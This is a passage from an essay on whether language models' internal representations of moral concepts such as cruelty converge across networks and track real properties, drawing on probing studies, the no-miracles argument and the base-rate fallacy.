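Reblitz-Richardson measured relations by the cosine between probe directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The mean cosine was 0.26 across the six foundations and 0.013 across six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) whose probes were built in the same way. The moral directions are therefore distinct but share a component, something like a general signal that a sentence concerns morality. Reblitz-Richardson notes that it could instead reflect emotional charge, since moral sentences tend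 to be emotional. The shared component appeared early in training, with the mean cosine rising from 0.06 before training to 0.34 after 5,000 steps and then declining slowly.

The directions showed no sign of the individualising and binding groups, but the test could hardly have detected them. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. The test ranks the predicted division among these ten by how much more similar the directions are within groups than between them. Even if the predicted division ranked first, that would happen by chance one time in ten, which misses the usual threshold of one in twenty. In the smallest model, it ranked no higher than fourth at any layer.

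The two studies can be roughly compared. At a middle layer of Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model, Loyalty and Authority had the highest cosine of any pair (0.33), and Fairness was closer to Authority (0.29) than to Care (0.26), as in most of Yu and colleagues' models. But Sanctity had a cosine of 0.30 with Authority and clustered with Care at most layers, whereas Yu and colleagues found that Sanctity and Care each stood alone. Differences of a few hundredths, estimated from 32 pairs of sentences, are weak evidence. Reblitz-Richardson's three models also all belong to the OLMo family and learned from similar text.

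Reblitz-Richardson recomputed one model's directions for the moral foundations from a published set of vignettes and compared them with the directions from the original sentences. For each foundation, the cosine between the two directions was only between 0.07 and 0.21. Using just five vignettes per foundation adds noise. But if the direction for Care depends this much on the sentences researchers use to find it, a mismatch between two models may come from the sentences rather than from a difference between the models.

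By contrast, Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, report that several mid-sized models arrange the foundations in a hierarchy consistent with the theory. They also compared the models with human brain activity. In the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain's inner surface, the pattern of similarities among moral stimuli matched the models' middle layers best. The same layers predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

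Two models can each resemble people without resembling each other, though. If the similarity tables of two models each correlate at *r* with the human table, the correlation between the models' tables can be as low as 2*r*² − 1. With *r* = 0.5 this minimum is −0.5, and the models' tables must correlate positively only if *r* exceeds about 0.71.

### Space, time and colour

For time and place, theorists can say in advance what shape a representation should have. Karkada and colleagues derive it from the regularity in how often months occur together. If *x* runs from −1 to 1 over the year, they prove that the vector for the month at *x* should, up to rotation and overall scale, have the entries

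*a*₁cos π*x*, *a*₁sin π*x*, *a*₂cos 2π*x*, *a*₂sin 2π*x*, …  with *a*ₙ² = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²*n*²)

where σ measures how slowly the association between two months fades as the interval grows. The amplitudes *a*ₙ shrink as *n* rises, so the first two entries dominate and the months form a circle. The same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve for historical years. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model. Different networks should therefore converge on these shapes if they learn the same regularity. Moral concepts have no agreed coordinate from which to derive such a shape. The nearest thing is the division into individualising and binding concerns, on which the evidence is mixed.

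Spatial and temporal representations are coarser than they are reputed to be. Llama-2 probes predict the year a historical figure died with an R² of 0.79 to 0.84, compared with 0.42 to 0.57 for averaged word vectors. But Barenholtz found that nearly all of the variation lies between centuries, and that no representation put people in a meaningful order within a century. The smallest Llama-2 model was typically off by 95 years. This coarse sorting by century is similar to sorting wrongs into moral foundations.

 

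There is also evidence about time from commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* describes a method that needs only the vector a model returns for a text. The method draws an axis from a few early texts to a few late ones and ranks other texts along it. With models from companies including OpenAI and Google, it recovers much of the chronological order of texts such as US presidents' State of the Union addresses.

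Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested how well language models capture the structure of a perceptual property, colour. They gave six models descriptions of colours in several languages and compared each model's similarity table with one from a standard colour space, in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. The match, measured by CKA, was 0 to 0.2, while the match between descriptions of the same colours in different languages was 0.15 to 0.7. Yet at the layers where the match with human vision peaked, probes classified colours with up to 96.7 per cent accuracy. Probes can therefore identify colours almost perfectly even when a model's relations among them match human vision poorly, and the same could be true of moral concepts.

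Loyola and colleagues did not compare the models with one another. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares three models that process both images and text, and reports that their similarity tables for colour correlate strongly. The shared arrangement differs from the colour wheel because hues that people call green are bunched together. The models represent colour similarly partly because they learned the same words for it.

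### Whether abstract concepts converge less

Cruelty is more abstract than Lyon or green, so models' representations of it might converge less. Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, asked 40 German speakers to pick the odd one out from sets of three nouns. From 9,880 choices they built a similarity table for 40 nouns and compared it with tables from five older language models. The correlations ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec, a set of static word vectors. Agreement dropped substantially when the researchers removed from the vectors whatever predicted a word's concreteness. Removing word frequency, length or spelling similarity had no comparable effect.

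The experiment shows that people and models both separate concrete nouns from abstract ones, and that this separation accounts for much of their agreement. The researchers had also chosen the nouns to vary in concreteness. The result doesn't show that people and models agree more about concrete words, nor does it establish whether models agree less about justice than about tables.

Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, analysed the words that people associate with 7,619 nouns and found that their associations were more alike for concrete nouns. The correlation was only 0.17, so concreteness accounts for under 3 per cent of the variation between nouns in how alike the associations are. Durstewitz also asks, but does not test, whether people share ethical concepts with descriptive content, such as *cruel*, more than general ones such as *good*. If they do, networks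 might converge more on a feature for cruelty than on one for wrongness.

### Similar representations and different verdicts

Even a close match between representations would not guarantee the same answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right, with a CKA of 0.897 against 0.830 and a neighbour overlap of 0.645 against 0.584. Mathematics was an exception. Similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. The absolute CKA values are not very reliable, since networks with random parameters scored higher than trained ones, but neighbour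 overlap shows the same difference between the two groups of problems.

 

None of these problems was a moral dilemma. *Virtue Semantics* comes closer. It compares several ways of estimating how much weight Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 give to different virtues. For each model, the different methods gave at least partly inconsistent estimates, and even the most consistent model's values did not closely match its choices in simple dilemmas. If a model's representations predict its own verdicts this loosely, similar representations in two models are weak evidence that their verdicts agree.

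Reblitz-Richardson studied dilemmas in which two moral foundations conflict, such as one where a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's agony, which sets Care against Authority. On average, the directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction, against 4 per cent for unrelated foundations. Much of the remainder seems to reflect narrative style, but in any case we can infer little from the positions of Care and Authority about how a model represents a conflict between them.

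### What a fair comparison would require

The results for different properties are hard to set side by side:

| Property | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Place | R² of probes, Llama-2 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Year of death | R² of probes, Llama-2 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Colour words | CKA with human colour space, six models | 0 to 0.2 |
| Pain | AUC on written sentences, 25 models | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Moral foundations | Distance on Reddit posts, seven raw models | 0.16 to 0.71 |

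The moral and spatial figures are in different units, and no row compares one model's representations with another's. A fair test would run moral and spatial inputs through the same models, using the same measure and correction for chance. No known study does this, though one may exist.

Such a test could use base models from separate training runs, because instruction tuning alters moral directions and because a base model and its tuned version are not independent. Each model would receive, say, 1,000 place names and 1,000 short descriptions of conduct. For every pair of models, researchers would compute the neighbour overlap on each set, at a layer fixed in advance, and correct for chance by shuffling the inputs. They would then average the difference between the two corrected scores over all pairs. They should estimate the margin of error by resampling training runs, since seven runs yield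 21 pairs but only seven independent units.

Neighbour overlap falls as inputs become more alike, so 1,000 variations on cruelty would be a harder test than 1,000 towns spread over the globe. To adjust for this, researchers could measure the overlap between copies of one model that differ only in their random starting point, which shows how much agreement each set allows, and express the agreement between model families as a fraction of it. They could also compute a baseline by shuffling places only within countries and descriptions only within moral foundations. Agreement above that baseline would mean that the models share more than these coarse categories. A third set, of distressing events that involve no wrongdoing, such as earthquakes and illnesses, would help separate moral content from emotional charge.

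Probe scores for longitude and cruelty are also hard to compare because the labels differ in quality. A town's longitude is known almost exactly, but people disagree about how cruel an act is. If the average ratings of two similar groups of people correlate at ρ, no feature can be expected to correlate with either group's average ratings above √ρ. When ρ = 0.64, this limit is 0.8, so a cruelty feature with a correlation of 0.75 would be close to the limit, while a longitude feature with the same correlation would leave much of the variation unexplained.

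## The argument restated for trained networks

Realists about physics argue from the success of a theory to its truth. A trained network contains no statements that could be true, and the evidence concerns many networks at once, so the argument needs more steps. They form a ladder of five claims, each bolder than the last:

1. *Success*: the networks do their tasks well.
2. *Similarity*: they do so through similar features.
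3. *Common cause*: the similarity is no coincidence, because the same thing produces it in all of them.
4. *World*: that cause is a property in the world, which the features track.
5. *Independence*: the property does not depend on what people think of it.

One can accept any of these claims and reject the next. An engineer who wants a probe that works on several models needs only the claim of similarity. Someone who believes that networks have detected a moral fact about cruelty needs all five, and also a reason to call the property moral.

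### The evidence for each claim

Language models predict text well, but this is a success of the whole network. A model might write fluent prose without using its cruelty feature, which is why the similarity claim contains the word "through". Most measures of convergence do not test whether a network relies on a feature, which only an intervention such as steering can show. For moral features, the results of interventions are mixed. Steering shifts models' answers, but Liga and colleagues found that the information distinguishing moral standards from other kinds contributes little to moral verdicts.

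The case for a common cause is stronger. Shuffling tests have ruled out chance as the source of the neighbour overlap, and Ramidi and Scharp (2026) collect further evidence in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. Schnaus and colleagues, for example, paired a vision model's categories with a language model's words using only the similarities inside each model. The resulting image classifier, made without any labelled pictures, was right 51 per cent of the time on a ten-category test, where guessing gives 10 per cent.

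Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations align, but they deny that the shared structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. They suggest three other sources for it: the algorithms that produce the vectors, the way human brains process information, and conditions peculiar to human life on Earth. If the algorithms are the source, the argument would show only that the alignment has a common cause, because that cause would lie in the networks and not in the world. Conditions peculiar to Earth don't weaken the argument for longitude, because longitude is a fact about Earth. The suggestion about brains matters most for cruelty, because creatures with different minds might not sort harmful acts as people do.

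The LessWrong forum post *An Ontology of Representations* similarly holds that networks converge on the statistical signature of the human-scale world, not on an objective reality. Even if that is right, the world claim could still be true, because towns and acts of cruelty are part of the human-scale world.

Even for longitude, whether a property is real and whether it is independent of what people think are separate questions. The zero line at Greenwich is a convention, but Lyon lies west of Geneva whatever anyone thinks. However, the longitude feature partly reflects countries, whose borders exist only because people recognise them. A cruelty feature could depend on people in a similar way. If it tracks what writers condemn, it tracks a real property of acts, so the world claim is true, but the independence claim is false because acts would lose that property if writers changed their minds.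 Cruelty involves minds in either case, since someone suffers and someone intends it, but independence requires only that whether an act is cruel does not depend on anyone's opinion of whether it is.

### How Huh and colleagues reach reality

Huh and colleagues measured how similar networks' representations are. They relate their hypothesis to *convergent realism*, the view that science is converging on the truth, and propose that networks are recovering ever better representations of the world behind their data. Their argument moves from the second claim to the fourth. In between, they discuss causes of the similarity, but those causes do not settle what the networks converge on.

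Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why networks converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for differences. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation available. And networks favour simple solutions, more strongly as they grow. All three reasons would also apply to networks trained only on a vast library of horoscopes, with many tasks about star signs. Those networks might well converge, and their shared features would reflect astrologers' beliefs. Huh and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect a model of reality to be useful for tasks that are "grounded in reality". The inference from convergence to reality depends largely on that condition. It holds for longitude, because a model that misplaces towns will make mistakes about journeys and time zones. Whether it holds for moral judgment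 is in dispute.

They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and a camera or a writer turns each event into an observation by a one-to-one rule, so that no information is lost. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such network assigns vectors *f* for which

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant

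Here *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur close together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are the probabilities of each alone. The inner product is therefore high for things that occur together more often than they would by chance. Because a one-to-one rule leaves all these probabilities unchanged, a network trained on pictures and one trained on text end up with the same table of similarities.

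This proves convergence on a pattern of co-occurrence. It shows convergence on the world only if the events are real events, and Huh and colleagues remark that an event may be "any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning". They also acknowledge that the one-to-one rule is unrealistic, since touch conveys shapes but not colours, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Cruelty is a similar case because it depends on motive, and a photograph of someone causing pain may not show whether that person is a torturer or a surgeon.

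Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest one holds that networks share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations, and the strong one holds that they are recovering the structure of reality. Landau and Keren think the appeal to convergent realism makes the strong reading hard to avoid. The modest reading is also incomplete, because researchers do not agree on what object the representations converge to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes.

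### Arguments about a single system

Philosophers had meanwhile applied the no-miracles argument to individual AI systems. In 2024, Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel argued that an AI version of the argument is as good as the original. Their main example was AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In the field's standard competition, its median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. Such accuracy is likely if the program represents proteins accurately and unlikely otherwise, so the program probably represents them accurately. The argument also needs a premise about how common successful systems are, or it commits the base-rate fallacy.

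One obstacle to restating the argument for trained networks is that a network contains nothing that is true or false. The philosophers therefore replaced approximate truth with accurate representation. A map, for example, is not itself true, but it can correctly show the length of the Nile. Another obstacle is that, on some accounts, a model represents something only if a person intends it to. The philosophers answered with theories from the philosophy of mind that explain what brain states represent by their causes, structure or function. These theories could apply equally well to networks.

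The remaining obstacle is that nobody can point to a theory inside the network. But scientists do not get predictions from isolated theories either. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted the position of Neptune in 1846, he combined Newton's law of gravitation with estimated masses, mathematical approximations and the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb about planetary spacing that is far from true. The three philosophers conclude that success is evidence that the whole apparatus is accurate. This makes the argument easier to defend but less useful here, because it gives no reason to think that any particular feature is accurate.

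Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, weaken the conclusion further. They infer only that a successful system contains *quasi-representations*, states that would count as representations if they were about something. Cracks in a rock that matched the streets of Lyon would not be about Lyon, but a visitor who used them as a map would find the way. The argument for this weaker conclusion is more plausible, and anti-realists can accept it too.

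The weaker notion also removes a tension in the 2024 argument. Its proponents held that AlphaFold 2 would succeed for the same reason even if it had popped into existence fully formed on DeepMind's servers. But on some of the theories of content they relied on, what a state is about depends on its history. On those theories, the states of a program without a history would be about nothing, though they could still be quasi-representations.

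The main example in 2026 is GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model, which forecasts about as accurately as traditional physics-based models and sometimes more so. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, adapted tools made for language models to GraphCast's intermediate layers and found features with a physical interpretation. These are plausible candidates for quasi-representations. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against the charges that the notion is trivial and underspecified. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, raise the separate difficulty that most successful outputs of such models resemble accommodation more than prediction. A simpler limitation for the ladder is that the world claim requires a feature to track a particular property, and quasi-representation omits the relation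 that would determine which property it tracks.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the argument twice to defend explaining networks by their features. They first argue that a network's success at new predictions would be miraculous unless its representations roughly corresponded to entities and laws in the training data, "and thus in the natural world". They then argue that if a researcher's explanation of a network correctly predicts the activity in every layer, and its features behave as expected when researchers alter them, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly describe what the network computes.

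The second application is more convincing because researchers can check it inside the network. It supports realism about features as variables in a computation, much as physicists are realists about particles they cannot see. But a cruelty feature could be real in this sense and still correspond to nothing outside the network except a habit of writers. The first application is meant to rule that out, but it depends on the step from the training data to the world, marked by the word "thus". That step generally works for the position of Lyon, because most writers get it right. Training data about cruelty contain people's verdicts, and moral realists and their opponents disagree about whether we can infer facts from those verdicts.

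### What recurrence adds

A single successful system is evidence only that the system is accurate as a whole. Comparing many systems can help identify which features matter for success. If a hundred successful networks share one feature and differ in most others, the features that differ cannot be necessary for success, but the shared one might be. If a feature appeared in strong networks and was missing from weak ones of the same design, that would link it to success, which studying one network could not do.

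Recurrence does not show that the shared component is accurate, though. John Couch Adams calculated a position for Neptune independently of Le Verrier, but he too started from the Titius–Bode law, which both had taken from the astronomy of their day. Both succeeded even though the law puts Neptune about 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the actual figure is about 30. Researchers should therefore also disable the shared feature in each network and see whether performance falls.

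### Similarity does not fix content

Even if a feature recurs in every successful network and each of them relies on it, the question of what it represents remains. Landau and Keren raise this question against the Platonic hypothesis, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also causes it. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is never in error, whereas we would like to say that it represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*.

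A cruelty feature faces the same problem. In this invented example, the feature responds both to cruel acts and to disapproving words:

| Text | Feature | If it represents cruelty | If it represents cruelty or disapproving words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boy burns a cat for fun | Active | Correct | Correct |
| "It was vile and shameful to give the beggar bread" | Active | Mistaken | Correct |
| A boy feeds a cat | Inactive | Correct | Correct |

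The activity is the same under both interpretations, so finding the feature in a thousand networks would not help decide between them. Each network would produce the same second column. Even a similarity score of 1 between every pair of networks would be consistent with both interpretations.

Experiments can settle part of this. If the feature stayed inactive for the sentence about the beggar, it would not be responding to disapproving words alone. But even with a complete record of when a feature is active, someone must still decide which activations are mistakes. The same problem arises with longitude. A map shows where the Llama-2 feature departs from true longitude, but not whether the feature represents longitude poorly or represents something coarser well, such as a place's region.

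Landau and Keren also see the problem in the findings of Gröger and colleagues. They describe that work as proving that larger models offer more chance correlations between activations and properties, but the proof is about similarity scores between networks. Calibration can remove chance agreement between networks. Even if all the agreement were genuine, though, what a feature represents would remain an open question.

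### Replies from use and causal role

One response to Fodor is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan derived such functions from evolution. On this view, the dog state represents dogs because responding to dogs made it useful to our ancestors, and it is in error when a horse in poor light triggers it. Networks did not evolve, but they were trained. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that when training has selected internal states for responding to particular conditions in the world, and those states influence what the model writes, its words have meaning independently of any human reader. Landau and Keren find support in Nicholas Shea's theory, on which learning and feedback can give a state its function without evolution.

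This gives a cruelty feature definite content, though perhaps not the content its name implies. Training on raw text rewards a feature for improving the prediction of the next word. If the feature did so by signalling that the writer was about to condemn someone, then that is its function, and its response to the sentence about the beggar is correct. Later training could change the function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* mentions training models to be factual, which ties their states to conditions outside the text. But when human raters reward a model for recognising cruelty, the standard of success is the raters' opinion. The reply from use may then establish the world claim without supporting independence.

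On this view, two networks can also have similar representations that differ in content. Suppose one company trains a network to remove insults from a website and another trains a network to find abuse in care-home records. The two networks might arrange the same sentences almost identically, yet a feature they share could have the function of detecting insulting language in one and mistreatment in the other. Landau and Keren therefore doubt that anyone can assess what a network represents without reference to a task.

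A second response looks at causes and effects inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests, paraphrased from earlier work by Harding, for whether activity represents a property:

- The activity must carry information about the property, so that a probe can read it.
- The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance.
- Misrepresentation must be possible, so that inserting the activity for one input into the processing of another makes the network treat the second as having the property.

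These tests are stricter than any comparison of similarity tables. They rule out features that a probe can read but the network ignores. They do not solve the disjunction problem, because the researcher supplies the name of the property. For example, inserting a feature's activity might make a model call a harmless act cruel. We would expect this whether the feature represented cruelty or the disjunctive property "cruelty or disapproving words".

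How later parts of the network use the feature is more informative. Landau and Keren, following Shea, treat this use as part of what fixes the feature's content. A cruel act invites condemnation, but it also has a victim, who is deliberately hurt and may be afraid. The feature's role fits cruelty if activating it makes a model more likely to say that someone was in pain and would avoid the perpetrator, and it fits disapproval if activating it only makes the model add words like "shameful".

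Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that such methods explain how a network works but need not give scientists a representation from which to draw conclusions about the world. In ordinary modelling, scientists agree on what each part of a model stands for, but users of a general-purpose network have no such agreement. Kieval's objection concerns what people can learn from a network, so it does not show that a cruelty feature lacks content. But anyone using the feature to settle whether a disputed act was cruel would need grounds for interpreting it as a guide to cruelty, and its agreement with people on undisputed acts would not be enough.

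Kieval's own solution is to build knowledge of the subject into the network's design. AlphaFold 2's designers, for instance, required its estimated distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. Such constraints give some reason to think that what the network learns corresponds to real structure, even if nobody can say exactly what each part represents. Language models have no comparable constraints for geography or ethics, and there is no agreed theory of cruelty to build in. The solution also limits arguments from convergence. If every protein network obeys the triangle inequality because its designers imposed it, the networks' agreement on it is no evidence that they discovered it.

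## Why success alone does not make truth probable

Even if everyone agreed on which property a feature was supposed to track, the feature's success would not show how likely it is to track that property. Scientific realists have the same problem when they argue that a true theory would probably succeed and a false one probably would not. Both claims can be correct even if most successful theories are false.

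### A test for a rare disease

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test always gives a positive result for people who have it, and wrongly gives one for 5 per cent of people who don't. Among 1,000 people, the test will be positive for the one who is ill and for about 50 who are healthy. So if someone chosen at random tests positive, the probability that they are ill is only about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent. The 5 per cent false positive rate can mislead people into thinking the probability is 95 per cent.

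The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of inferring from evidence that something is probable while ignoring how common or probable it was beforehand. Magnus and Callender (2004) note in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that physicians make it too. The test is still useful, because a positive result raises the probability of illness twentyfold and only 51 people then need a better test.

Bayes's theorem gives the general rule. Let *T* stand for having the disease and *S* for testing positive, and read P(*S*|*T*) as the probability of *S* given *T*. Then

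P(*T*|*S*) = P(*S*|*T*)P(*T*) / [P(*S*|*T*)P(*T*) + P(*S*|not *T*)P(not *T*)]

P(*T*) is the *prior*, the probability of *T* before the evidence, and P(*T*|*S*) is the *posterior*, its probability after the evidence. P(*S*|*T*) and P(*S*|not *T*) are the *likelihoods*. They describe how reliable the test is, but the posterior also depends on the prior.

### Howson's objection

In 2000, the philosopher Colin Howson argued that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy. Let *T* mean that a theory is approximately true and *S* that it is successful. The realist claims that P(*S*|*T*) is high and P(*S*|not *T*) is low, and infers that P(*T*|*S*) is high. To show how this inference can fail, *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck, 2023) uses values of 0.95 for P(*S*|*T*) and 0.05 for P(*S*|not *T*). If the prior P(*T*) is 0.001, the posterior P(*T*|*S*) is only about 0.019,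 whereas a prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.95.

An anti-realist who thinks that true theories are very rare can therefore accept both premises and reject the conclusion. The realist could add the premise that true theories are not so rare, but the anti-realist denies this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument about neural representations has the same gap, because they infer from a network's success that its representations correspond to the world, without considering how common such correspondence is.

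Stathis Psillos replied that base rates can sometimes be ignored. He argued that only truth explains a theory's success, so it does not matter that most theories are false. Dyck answers that illness explains a positive test and health does not, so by the same reasoning doctors should tell all 51 people that they are ill. *The No-Miracles Argument Does Not Commit the Base-Rate Neglect Fallacy* argues instead that people commit the fallacy only if they have access to the base rate, which realists don't. This may show that realists are not being careless, but they still need the base rate to conclude that a successful theory is probably true, just as a doctor would need some idea of how common a disease was to tell a patient that he probably had it.

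Howson (2013), in *Exhuming the no-miracles argument*, concluded that there was no realistic hope of reviving the argument. Even if his objection is correct, truth may be common among theories, and success may be some evidence of truth.

### Wholesale and retail arguments

Magnus and Callender find the same fault in the main argument against realism, the pessimistic induction. If most successful past theories were false, the reason could be that success is a poor sign of truth or, as Peter Lewis had pointed out, that true theories were rare. They call both this argument and the no-miracles argument *wholesale*, because each is meant to cover all or most theories of mature science. *Retail* arguments concern one kind of thing, such as atoms or neutrinos.

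"Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy" presents the wholesale realist with a dilemma. Any way of finding out what share of current theories is true must rely on independent grounds for thinking that particular theories are true, which would make the no-miracles argument unnecessary. Without such a way, the realist has to assume that the share is large, which begs the question. Diagnostic tests avoid the dilemma because people with the disease eventually develop symptoms, so doctors can check a positive result later, whereas no comparable later sign reveals that a theory is true.

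Retail arguments, which concern particular theories, often have the evidence that wholesale arguments about science in general lack. Physicists came to believe in atoms after Einstein and Smoluchowski explained how invisible molecules would jostle particles suspended in a liquid, and Jean Perrin's experiments in 1908 confirmed their predictions. They did not need to count how many atomic theories had turned out true. Base rates did matter in the search for the W particle, which carries the weak nuclear force, because other collisions can leave similar traces. But physicists could calculate how often this happens from theories they had tested separately. Magnus and Callender conclude that only retail debates are worth having, though they concede that the line between wholesale and retail is not sharp.

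On this view, the case for the longitude feature should rest on what researchers know about that feature, not on the success of neural networks in general. Researchers have the true coordinates of thousands of towns and can see directly where the feature is wrong. This evidence is more like the patients' symptoms than a positive test.

### Calculating the prior from the rate of success

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a repair to the argument in 2018. They accept Howson's objection to arguments about a single theory, but think that Putnam was arguing from the success of science as a whole. A lottery with a million possible numbers illustrates the difference. One observer sees that a ticket-holder has won and suspects fraud because the chance was one in a million. If all million tickets were sold, however, someone was bound to win. Another observer learns that only ten were sold,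 and has good reason to suspect fraud because a fair lottery would probably have had no winner. Likewise, to judge what a theory's success shows, we need to know how many scientists have tried to find a successful theory.

Let *r* be the share of tested theories in some field that succeeded. If we know nothing about a new theory except that it belongs to the field, we can treat it as a random draw, so its probability of success is *r*. Write *a* for P(*S*|*T*) and *b* for P(*S*|not *T*). Since every successful theory is either true or false,

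*r* = *a*P(*T*) + *b*(1 − P(*T*))

Solving for the prior gives

P(*T*) = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

and Bayes's theorem then gives the posterior:

P(*T*|*S*) = *a*P(*T*) / *r*

An anti-realist who accepts *a*, *b* and *r* can no longer choose an arbitrarily small prior. Because *a* − *b* cannot exceed 1, the prior is at least *r* − *b* whenever *r* is larger than *b*.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, who extended the argument to AlphaFold 2, give an example in which 90% of true theories succeed (*a* = 0.9), 10% of false theories succeed (*b* = 0.1), and 30% of all theories succeed (*r* = 0.3). The prior probability that a theory is true is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, and the posterior probability, given that it succeeds, is 0.9 × 0.25/0.3 = 0.75. In a field of 1,000 theories, 250 would be true, and 225 of those would succeed, along with 75 of the 750 false ones. So 225 of the 300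 successful theories would be true, although most theories in the field fail.

The result is sensitive to the success rate. With the same likelihoods:

| Success rate *r* | Prior P(*T*) | Posterior P(*T*\|*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.9375 |

If the success rate *r* falls from 0.3 to 0.15, a successful theory becomes more likely false than true. At 0.1, false theories alone would account for all the successes. Dawid and Hartmann show that the posterior always exceeds one half if *r* is more than twice *b*, the rate at which false theories succeed. A low success rate is therefore enough if *b* is low enough. But a small error in *b* matters as much as one in *r*. If *r* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the posterior falls from 0.75 to 0.43.

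### Objections to the repair

The calculation needs a *reference class*, the population from which we take the base rate. Magnus and Callender doubt that anyone can count, or even fairly sample, all the theories that scientists have considered. Accepted theories are much easier to count, but scientists accepted them largely because they succeeded. In that population almost every theory succeeds, whether true or false, so *b* is close to 1 and success is almost no evidence of truth.

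*The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy (2019)* argues that realists defend only "well-established" theories, so the low rate of truth among theories in general is irrelevant. The rate may be higher among well-established theories. But if scientists established them by their success, the same difficulty returns. If scientists established them by something else, the realist needs to explain why that is a sign of truth. Dyck makes a related point about all the theories that scientists select for testing. Scientists have already eliminated the obviously bad ones, so a false theory in this class is more likely to succeed than a false theory picked at random. Narrowing the class may therefore raise the prior, but it also raises *b*.

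Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, questions whether the success of some theories in a field is any evidence about a new one. He imagines some ancient Greek weather forecasters who have had some success, and asks why we should expect the same of a newcomer about whom we know nothing except that she forecasts the weather. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, replies that if this is all we know, her chance of success must equal the success rate we expect of the group, and each earlier success changes that expectation. Suppose the group's success rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, so that we expect 0.4. One success is three times as probable if the rate is 0.6, so the probability of 0.6 rises to 0.75 and the expected rate to 0.5. Anyone who thinks the newcomer is different should say how. This is a reasonable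 defence of the calculation, but moral features are different in obvious ways, since people supply the labels.

Boge also argues that rival theories limit the prior. Physicists use several models of the atomic nucleus that contradict one another. Some assume that its particles interact strongly, and others that they barely interact. If a field's theories fall into ten groups that cannot be true together, at most one group can be true. Boge infers that the prior cannot exceed 1 in 10. If true theories succeed with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, the success rate then cannot exceed 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the observed rate is 0.3, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Nyström suggests giving up the assumption that false theories rarely succeed. The calculation is still valid without it, but no longer supports realism.

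The more serious objection concerns the likelihoods. To measure *b*, we would have to collect false theories and see how often they succeed, but identifying the false ones already requires a way of telling truth from falsehood. Larry Laudan's list of successful theories now thought false is an argument that *b* is higher than realists suppose. Dawid and Hartmann show only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and leave realists to defend the likelihoods and the success rate. For machine-learning models, even the success rate is in dispute, since Pizzochero and Ratti would count few of the models' successes as predictions.

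### Which features to count

For a feature, *T* is the claim that it tracks the property researchers have named, and *S* is the claim that it passes their tests, for instance by predicting the property in new texts. The success rate could come from at least three populations.

One possible reference class is all the features in a network. Very few of them will track cruelty, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen feature does so is tiny. But researchers search for the feature that best separates cruel acts from others, and the more features they search, the more likely they are to find one that succeeds by chance. If a network has 10,000 features unrelated to cruelty, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a weak test, about 500 will pass.

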